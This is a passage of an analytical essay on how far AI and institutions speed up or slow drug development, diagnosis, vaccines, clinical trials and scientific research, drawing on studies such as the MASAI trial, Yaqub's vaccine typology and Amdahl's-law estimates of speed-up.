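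The best evidence on success rates comes from small companies. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that these companies' AI-enabled drugs passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, substantially more often than comparable drugs developed without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. An earlier analysis found success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, but it covered only 10 completed trials, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

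A higher Phase I rate is worth having even if Phase II doesn't improve. Putting 75% into the earlier calculation and leaving the other rates alone gives

0.750 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.106

or an overall success rate of 10.6% instead of 6.7%. If AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and so far they haven't. Still, the group is small, and companies that use AI may differ from others in which diseases they choose. Success rates for the industry as a whole have not changed.

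We would expect this pattern if AI improves molecules more than it improves the choice of target. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to stay in the body long enough, which matters in Phase I. Phase II tests whether blocking the target helps patients. For most of the drugs in Roland's comparison, researchers used AI to design a molecule for a target they already knew. Better predictions of protein structure also help researchers design the molecule, but they don't help much in choosing which protein to block. Scannell argues in an interview with decodingbio, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that training AI on data from poor biological models just produces wrong answers faster.

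### Predicting which patients will improve

Doctors also need to know which approved treatment will suit each patient. A trial can show that a drug helps on average without showing whom it helps, and researchers have hoped that machine learning would predict this.

Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They trained models to predict from patients' records at the start of a trial who would improve. The models were highly accurate within the trial that supplied their data, but did no better than chance in the others. Training the models on several trials together and testing them on the one left out did not help either.

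In Mullainathan and Rambachan's terms, the models may have learned a relationship that depended on unmeasured features, which changed from one trial to the next. The trials recruited different kinds of patients in different places. But the failure of pooling also suggests a simpler explanation, that the measured features carried little information about who would respond and the models had mostly learned chance patterns in each dataset. Data from more patients would reduce that problem, but it won't make up for a failure to record whatever determines a patient's response.

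Hospital models can fail in the same way even when the outcome is only hours ahead. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the first a higher risk 63% of the time. A coin toss would score 50%, and Epic had reported 76–83%.

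Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alarm in about 180 stays, but only 22 of these involved sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. Hospitals differ in their patients and in when they order tests, so the same entry in a record can mean different things at different hospitals. Epic later released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own records. That may well make it more accurate, but every hospital then needs its own data and its own checks, and a model trained at one hospital is no longer expected to work at another.

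### Simulated cases and real patients

General-purpose AI models are trained on far more medical text than any one hospital holds, and they now do very well on written cases. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

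This is a large advantage on a difficult task, and the emergency cases show that the system can do more than solve medical puzzles. But in a simulated case the diagnosis is already known, and a doctor has examined the patient and chosen which findings to record. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or come back a week later with a different story. The score also measures only diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have lived longer or suffered less.

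An AI model that identifies medical conditions well on its own can fail to help people do the same. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult an AI model, chosen at random from three, and the rest used whatever they normally would. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those without them. They often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. Testing the models alone would not have revealed this problem. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users.

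Breast screening has much better evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which AI chose which X-rays needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

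Finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and were often missed at the earlier one. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the standard set beforehand for showing that AI support was no worse. Before 2025, most claims for clinical AI depended on old records or written cases, so a randomised trial of this size with a real outcome is an important change. However, the trial took place in only one country, and other screening programmes use different machines and see different women.

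### The parts of medicine that are routine

Many treatments already pass the four tests of routine engineering. Vaccination, with its standardized core, is a clear case, and so are drugs that block stomach acid. Proton pump inhibitors are the main type of these drugs, and Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis in which every candidate succeeded against ulcers of the upper intestine.

Antibiotics are dependable partly because doctors can test them outside the patient. A laboratory grows bacteria from the infection, exposes them to several drugs and sees which ones stop the growth, usually within a day or two. Researchers have compared the test's results with what happened to patients, and infectious-disease specialists summarize the relationship roughly as the "90–60 rule". About 90% of patients recover if the test shows that their drug works on the bacteria, and about 60% recover if it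 shows that the drug doesn't, because many people fight off the infection anyway. The test is cheap and doctors can repeat it for each new patient, whereas psychiatrists have no comparable test for choosing an antipsychotic.

Many operations are routine for a different reason. A surgeon treating a cloudy lens or a worn hip can see the damaged part and replace it with a standard one, so she doesn't have to predict a long chain of reactions in the body. National registries also record when artificial hips need replacing, so surgeons know how often they fail. *How long does a hip replacement last?* (Evans et al., 2019) used such registries to estimate that 89% of hip replacements last 15 years and 58% last 25. Surgery for long-term back pain is much less dependable, even though the surgeons have similar training and work in the same hospitals, because a scan often can't show which part of the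 spine is causing the pain.

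## How much of the delay is caused by institutions?

Hip and back surgeons work within the same institutions but get very different results. Vaccines allow a larger comparison. Largely the same regulators, companies and universities have worked on vaccines for dozens of diseases, yet some vaccines came quickly, others took a century and some still don't exist.

### Why some diseases have vaccines

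Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, compared AIDS with 33 other infectious diseases, using two questions to sort them into four groups. The first is whether researchers can safely learn from trials in people, which depends on whether the illness normally clears up, perhaps with routine treatment. The second is whether there is a good animal model, meaning an animal that gets a similar disease.

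| | Good animal model | No good animal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe to learn in people** | Influenza, tetanus, cholera, typhoid, *Streptococcus pyogenes* sepsis | Measles, mumps, rubella, adenovirus, chickenpox, whooping cough |
| **Not safe** | Polio, hepatitis A and B, meningitis, diphtheria, yellow fever, anthrax, rabies, human papillomavirus, rotavirus, chlamydia, syphilis, Ebola | AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria, dengue, gonorrhoea, hepatitis C, Epstein-Barr virus, herpes simplex, *Shigella* dysentery, cytomegalovirus |

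None of the ten diseases in the last group had a good vaccine when Yaqub wrote. Tuberculosis and malaria had weak ones, and most of the others had none. In the other three groups, 20 of the 24 diseases had a vaccine. The Ebola vaccine was still in trials, and Yaqub suggests that antibiotics had reduced the demand for vaccines against the remaining three. Money doesn't explain the pattern well, because HIV had no vaccine despite a large potential market and almost $1 billion a year in research funding.

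Diphtheria, polio and yellow fever were once in the last group too. As with hepatitis C drugs, a better test came first. Researchers developed better animal models, and then reliable vaccines for all three. Monkeys don't normally catch polio, for example, but they became visibly paralysed when researchers injected the virus into their brains. *Knowledge Accumulation and the Development of Poliomyelitis Vaccines* argues that institutions also mattered, because they shaped the instruments, skills and organisation that researchers needed to build on earlier results.

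HIV drugs and HIV vaccines make a closer comparison, because the virus and the regulators were the same. Both lacked good animal models. But dying patients accepted drugs with severe side effects, so doctors could test early drugs in people and improve them until they worked extremely well. Vaccines go to healthy people, who would not take such risks. A trial might have to last 30 years to rule out that a vaccine made from weakened HIV slowly causes AIDS. The comparison is imperfect because HIV also mutates unusually fast and almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so vaccine designers have no successful immune response to copy.

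The main weakness of the four groups is that Yaqub sorted the diseases already knowing which had vaccines. Some of the choices look odd. Yaqub counts gonorrhoea and *Shigella* as unsafe, even though antibiotics can cure both and researchers have deliberately infected volunteers with them, but counts tetanus, which often kills, as safe. Moving a few diseases to other groups would weaken the pattern, so what has happened since the sorting is a fairer test.

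### How the predictions turned out

Yaqub expected that an HIV vaccine would either not come soon or be weak. Researchers stopped three more large trials between 2020 and 2023 because the vaccines did not protect people, and no HIV vaccine has reached the market. Yaqub also suggested that other approaches might do better, and the drug lenacapavir has. Doctors first used it to treat people with HIV, but it also prevents infection when injected twice a year. In one trial, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught HIV.

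Dengue and malaria now have useful vaccines, which fits the theory because researchers had found a safer way to test vaccines against both diseases in people. For malaria, they let infected mosquitoes bite vaccinated volunteers and treated anyone who fell ill. An early version of the vaccine RTS,S protected six of seven volunteers in 1997. For dengue, American researchers made a weakened virus and gave it to 41 volunteers. It infected all 20 who had received a placebo and none of the 21 who had received the vaccine. Brazil approved a single-dose vaccine based on this work in November 2025.

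The first dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, shows what can happen without such learning. The Philippines had given it to more than 800,000 children when its maker, Sanofi, announced in 2017 that the vaccine could make a later case of dengue worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. Antibody measurements in early trials had not revealed this risk.

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which was not among the 34 diseases, fits less well. In a 1960s trial, an RSV vaccine made the disease worse and two infants died. For decades afterwards, researchers had usable animal models but no vaccine. In 2013 they determined the shape that a protein on the virus's surface has before the virus enters a cell. Vaccines that hold the protein in that shape produce much stronger antibodies, and regulators approved the first ones in 2023. Researchers had not known the right target, a problem that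 neither of Yaqub's questions covers.

### What made the Covid-19 vaccines so fast

A vaccine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*. In January 2020, Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Moderna and US government scientists settled on their vaccine's design two days later, and that the first volunteer received it 63 days after that. At least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation by the end of the year, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

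GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the six companies in the American vaccine programme saved time.

| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal safety studies | Before trials in people | Partly alongside trials, or replaced by data on similar vaccines |
| Start of Phase III | Mostly after the earlier phases | Before Phase I had finished |
| One company's review of Phase II data | 6 months | 3 weeks |
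| Large-scale manufacture | Mostly after successful trials | During the trials |
| Safety follow-up before the regulator's decision | At least 6 months | About 2 months |

Most of these changes cut waiting time without reducing the evidence collected. Companies usually finish one step before starting the next, because a failure would waste whatever they had already spent on the next step. The US government took over much of that risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. The haste did leave some things unknown. For example, one company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

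Other steps could not be skipped. All six companies checked safety and antibodies in a small group before starting large trials. The large trials then had to wait for people to catch the disease. In Pfizer's, 162 people fell ill in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which was about the same size. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

Suppose 20,000 people in a trial receive a placebo and 0.4% of them fall ill each month. After two months, there will have been 160 cases in that group. If the disease were ten times rarer, it would take 20 months to reach the same number, however quickly the regulator worked. Covid-19 trials were fast partly because so many people were catching the disease.

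They also drew on earlier science. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* explains that research on RSV and on MERS, another coronavirus, had shown the value of holding a surface protein in its original shape. Before the pandemic, US government researchers had found two small changes that did this for coronaviruses.

The think tank IFP argues that the institutional delay came earlier. Scientists proposed using mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell, as a drug in 1988. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to get it into cells without provoking a harmful immune reaction. Funders rejected their proposals, top journals rejected their paper, and drug companies saw little profit in vaccines. IFP concludes that resources were the main limit, because the remaining problems were solved within months once governments paid.

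That is probably an overstatement. By 2020 companies had also improved the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and the same money in 2005 would have had to pay for that work first. The German company CureVac used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's modification, and its Covid-19 vaccine had an efficacy of only 48%, although newer variants of the virus may partly explain that result. More money and enthusiasm could well have brought mRNA vaccines forward by some years. But *Pandemics and the English Language* points out that scientists of the same calibre had worked on HIV vaccines for almost 40 years without success.

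In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sarewitz, who had used vaccination as the model of a technological fix, warned against expecting similar results in other areas. A vaccine trial gives a clear answer, but the benefit of a face mask depends on its material, how people wear it and how close they stand to each other. A century of research on masks has removed little of the uncertainty.

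### How long ordinary trials wait

Regulatory review takes up a small part of the time needed to develop a drug. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, estimated in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval. Phase I took 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6, Phase III 3.3 and the regulator's review 1.3. Instant approval would save about 12% of that time.

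Administration also takes up much of the other 9.2 years. In the United States, a company may begin human trials unless the FDA objects within 30 days. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Chinese regulators cut the average wait for permission from 501 days to 87 after reforms that began in 2015. Setting up a trial also requires hospitals to agree contracts and find staff. In 2025 the British government put the total set-up time for a commercial trial at about 250 days, compared with about 100 in Spain, and promised to reduce it to 150.

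Ethics review can be slow even when a study poses almost no risk. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes how researchers sought approval for one observational study at 43 American veterans' clinics. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. One committee exempted the study from review, while another rejected it as too risky. Since the study was the same everywhere, the differences came from the committees.

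Recruitment often takes longer than either. *Recruitment and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Walters et al., 2017) reviewed 151 publicly funded British trials. Only 56% reached their final recruitment target, and the typical hospital or clinic enrolled 0.92 patients a month. At that rate, 20 hospitals need about 16 months to enrol 300 patients. Sixty hospitals would need between five and six months, but each has to be set up first. As with cloud seeding, detecting small or variable effects requires larger trials, however well the trials are run.

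The British RECOVERY trial shows how much of this time institutions can save. It tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19 and enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the plan. It used short forms, drew on records that the health service already kept, and ran in about 175 hospitals. Within about 100 days it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. It also found no benefit from several other treatments, including hydroxychloroquine, which had looked promising in laboratory tests on cells. The quick results let doctors stop using these drugs sooner.

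A cheaper or faster trial system can still produce more good treatments. If trials cost half as much, the same budget would pay for twice as many, and if the success rate stayed the same, twice as many drugs would succeed.

### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah has suspended a rule to test the effect. Its AI office can suspend regulations for a company for one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In January 2026 the state let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

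The system renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines and charges $4 per renewal. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, the next 1,000 soon after it goes out, and only a random sample from then on. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the system immediately. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

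Patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic says its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. By a common rule, when nobody is harmed in *n* cases, the highest plausible rate of harm is about 3/*n*. For 600 renewals this is 0.5%, or 1 in 200, so the record cannot yet show that the system is safe enough for millions of patients.

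Agreement with doctors is also only an indirect measure of patients' health, since a doctor and an AI may both renew a drug that the patient should stop taking. Current practice is an imperfect standard too. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue, with little review of recent test results.

Later pilots follow the same pattern. In one with Legion Health, a mental health company, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so mistakes should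 do limited harm. Utah could waive its rules quickly, but it still needed to find out whether the systems were safe, and the cheapest way available was to have doctors check them.

### Do poor tests make regulators slow?

Regulators may demand long trials because no quicker test predicts harm. If so, they should relax their demands when a better test appears, and in several cases they have. Flu vaccine makers change the strains every year without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents flu, because regulators accept antibody levels as a guide to protection. Early HIV drug trials waited for patients to become seriously ill or die. Once researchers had shown that the amount of virus in the blood predicted these outcomes, the FDA accepted that measurement instead, and trials could finish in months.

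Regulators can also move quickly when a trial gives an obvious answer. In the first large trial of the HIV drug AZT, 19 patients taking the placebo died, compared with one taking the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, less than two years after the first patient took it.

Institutions have good reason to distrust a test that nobody has checked against real outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt and colleagues, 1991) reported that they also more than doubled the death rate. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

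Institutions caused part of the delay in introducing the malaria vaccine RTS,S. European regulators gave a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend wide use until 2021. The main trial had found more meningitis among vaccinated children, possibly by chance, and no laboratory test could settle the matter. The WHO therefore asked for a pilot in three African countries, and the pilot found no such risk. The uncertainty justified the pilot, but better organisation could have shortened the four years before it began in 2019.

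Some delays come from the law rather than from poor tests, as with generic drugs in the United States before 1984. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so a study of blood levels in a few dozen volunteers can usually show that it will work in the same way. This test was already available, but the law made it hard to sell a generic version of a newer drug without repeating the original trials or finding equivalent published ones. About 150 drugs had lost their patents but had no generic competitor. In 1984, Congress allowed companies to rely on the blood test, and generics spread rapidly.

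Sunscreen is a more recent example. Europeans have used the ingredient bemotrizinol since about 2000, but the FDA did not propose allowing it until December 2025. The agency reasonably wanted more data on how much of such chemicals the skin absorbs, but getting that data does not take 25 years.

Poor tests explain much of the caution about new drugs and vaccines, while law, habit and lack of staff explain much of the delay for products that people already understand. An extra year of review may prevent harm from an untested drug, but it mostly keeps patients waiting for a proven one.

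### Diseases with little market

The best evidence that institutions cause delay is that some vaccines were neglected for years after the science was ready. An Ebola vaccine had protected monkeys by 2005, but few people expected to make money from it, and trials in people began only during the West African epidemic of 2014. The vaccine proved highly effective in Guinea the next year, and regulators approved it in 2019. Yaqub had listed Ebola among the diseases with a good animal model, so the theory correctly implied that a vaccine was within reach.

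The delay was much longer for typhoid, whose vaccine barely changed for nearly 100 years, until 1989, presumably because rich countries had controlled the disease with clean water and sewers. A modern vaccine for meningitis A, which caused repeated epidemics across Africa, was also delayed. Companies already made modern meningitis vaccines for rich countries, but none designed for the African strain at a price African governments could pay. A project funded by the Gates Foundation developed one priced at less than 50 cents a dose. Vaccination began in 2010, and the epidemics of meningitis A stopped.

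In these cases, money and organisation produced a fairly predictable result because researchers already had a suitable target and ways to test a vaccine against it. HIV research had far more money but lacked good tests. Yaqub cites figures showing that vaccines received 64% of research spending on HIV and 71% on dengue, but only about 10% on typhoid and cholera. Yaqub suggests that funders could have made easier gains with typhoid and cholera.

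## Where has AI sped up research, and where has it not?

Money and organisation produced vaccines quickly when researchers already had a good way to test them. Similarly, in 2025 and 2026 AI sped up research most where a computer could check the answer, and least where someone had to grow cells, heat powders or recruit patients. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, also concludes that AI working alone is more credible where results can be verified quickly than where they depend on physical experiments.

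### Mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof checker verify every step. A proof that passes needs no further testing, whereas laboratory tests of a drug predict only roughly its effects in patients.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated proofs about how fast anyone can multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with *n* rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly to larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Over the following decades researchers lowered it to just above 2.37, and many believed the true limit was 2.

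*OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI posted a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which an internal model had found, and that Rafael Pass then published an independent proof. It also reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. The release included a machine-checked proof of part of the argument, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). For grids with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The result will not speed up today's chips, because it counts operations in a theoretical model.

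AI has also done very long calculations in physics. The science writer Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to calculate how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a level of precision called nine loops. Anthropic's model Claude did it within about a month, as he recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). Von Hippel wanted a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed to need too much computation. He didn't want one that required a new mathematical idea, because nobody can tell in advance how hard such an idea will be to find.

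OpenAI's matrix proofs came out of a much larger search. *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research problems. By late November the company had published 730 manuscripts in 375 series, and the average selected result had taken about three hours of computing. If each series answered one problem, the success rate was about 9%, not far above the 6.7% of drug programmes that reach approval. OpenAI can tolerate so many failures because each one takes hours of computing, while a failed drug can take years of trials.

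Checking results still takes effort, even in mathematics. Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had a formal version that a program could check. A correct result may also be uninteresting. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that these connections were often correct but unremarkable at first, and that specialists had to steer the work towards questions that mattered to their fields.

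### Research on existing data

Social scientists also do much of their work on computers, but no program can check whether their conclusions about a society are right. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial that began in March 2026. Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, gave 400 of them free access to its agent Claude Code for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

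Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. The effect of going from no AI to heavy use could also be larger than the trial found, because many people in the control group used AI anyway and the two groups' behaviour differed only moderately. For example, 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Researchers who chose to adopt coding agents produced more than those who did not, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

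### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects widely varying reports of how much time automation saves. One robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, or 1.7 times as fast. Another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist, who would have needed about half a day for each.

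Most of that second gain came from doing many experiments at once. The system handled 16 samples in parallel, day and night, so if every place was full, each experiment took about

(8 × 24 × 16) / 688 ≈ 4.5 hours

If half a day means half a working day, a single experiment was hardly faster than before. A chemist comparing hundreds of recipes gets the full benefit, but one who must see each result before planning the next experiment gets much less.

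Delays outside the laboratory can also offset the time that automation saves. In one protein engineering project, an automated system took 6 months, compared with 6 to 12 months for conventional work, partly because samples had to travel between sites. Its developers thought that continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

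Running experiments faster does little to speed up research if the results are misinterpreted. Critics say this happened at A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from the way they scattered X-rays. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray patterns with colleagues and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

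Critics of A-Lab argued that its software's analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds. The predicted materials had each kind of atom in its own place in the crystal, but in real materials different atoms often share places at random. A-Lab's developers accepted that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better, but said they had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Nobody disputes that the robots worked quickly, but automation had not made the identification of their products more reliable.

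Anthropic's search for new enzymes in September 2026 was quick because it needed no laboratory. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists use to edit genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Determining it will take experiments. AI's share of the credit is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the team there had already made essentially the same finding and had shared it with Claude before publication. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

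### More ideas than experiments

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time into more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said AI had moved their main bottleneck to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

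Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. How they check depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it.

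The survey relied on scientists' own estimates, and it recruited them through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. More hypotheses are not necessarily a problem, since a laboratory with more good ideas can choose better ones. But Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study had not measured the quality of the hypotheses. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which suggests some of the extra ideas are modest.

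Records of scientists' AI use fit the survey. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers mostly used it to analyse data and to write. They used it less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they had ranked as most important, and hardly at all for physical work.

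However, when OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI, 97.6% thought AI would bring it sooner. As EconoTimes points out in *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the survey measured expectations, not whether AI has already sped up discovery.

### Estimates for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how far AI could speed up a whole biomedical project. They took 20 speed-up figures from 16 publications, and most were either low (below 3 times) or very high (above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive tasks). They used the low figures to estimate that current AI could double the speed of both kinds of task, and the high figures to estimate that future systems could make physical tasks 25 times faster and cognitive tasks 100 times faster.

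The high speed-up figures come from narrow tasks. One AI system wrote a Wikipedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors say they need 10 to 40 hours. Another compared gene activity between samples in 5 minutes instead of 10 to 12 hours. Some of the other figures came from companies selling the technology. Such speed-ups are possible for some tasks, but a research project includes many others for which nobody has reported anything similar.

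The "cognitive" category also includes a lot of waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues counted everything except carrying out experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. They cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Reading papers faster could shorten those six hours, but most of the 17 weeks is institutional delay.

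Eight senior biomedical researchers compared the higher estimates with projects they had led, which took six years on average. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought a 100-fold speed-up was too optimistic. Seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven also thought the 25-fold estimate for carrying out experiments was too high. They were more open to large gains in paperwork. Four of seven found the estimate for ethics approval plausible, and four of eight found the estimate for writing papers plausible. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that a study of effects after three months has to last three months.

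Eight people are too few to represent the field. They also answered in 2025, before AI produced the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and might now be less sceptical about hypotheses. They would have less reason to revise their objections to faster experiments, because those results required no laboratory work. All eight expected that the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

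### The speed-up of a whole project

A project speeds up by less than its fastest step. Let *f* be the share of the original time that a step takes and *s* the number of times faster it becomes. If the steps follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on several processors. The sum in brackets is the share of the original time that remains. A step that takes as long as before has an *s* of 1. The table applies the estimates of Hebenstreit and colleagues to three cases.

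| Case | Share of time remaining | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes half the time and becomes 100 times faster; laboratory work is unchanged | 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505 | About 2 times |
| Laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster | 0.5/100 + 0.5/25 = 0.025 | 40 times |
| 10% of the time is fixed; thinking and laboratory work share the rest equally | 0.1 + 0.45/100 + 0.45/25 = 0.1225 | About 8 times |

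In the first case, even instant thinking would only double the speed, because the laboratory work would still take half the original time. In the last case, the speed-up can never exceed 10 times, because a tenth of the original time is fixed, and that tenth already makes up 82% of the time that remains. Making thinking ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only from 8.2 to 8.4 times, while halving the fixed part, perhaps through quicker approval, would raise it to nearly 14. Institutional delays that take up a small share of a slow project can therefore take up most of a fast one.

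Hebenstreit and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that AI could speed up, and 3 months of unavoidable biological waiting. With current AI, the project would take 19.5 months. With the higher estimates, it would take 3.6 months, 3 of them biological waiting.

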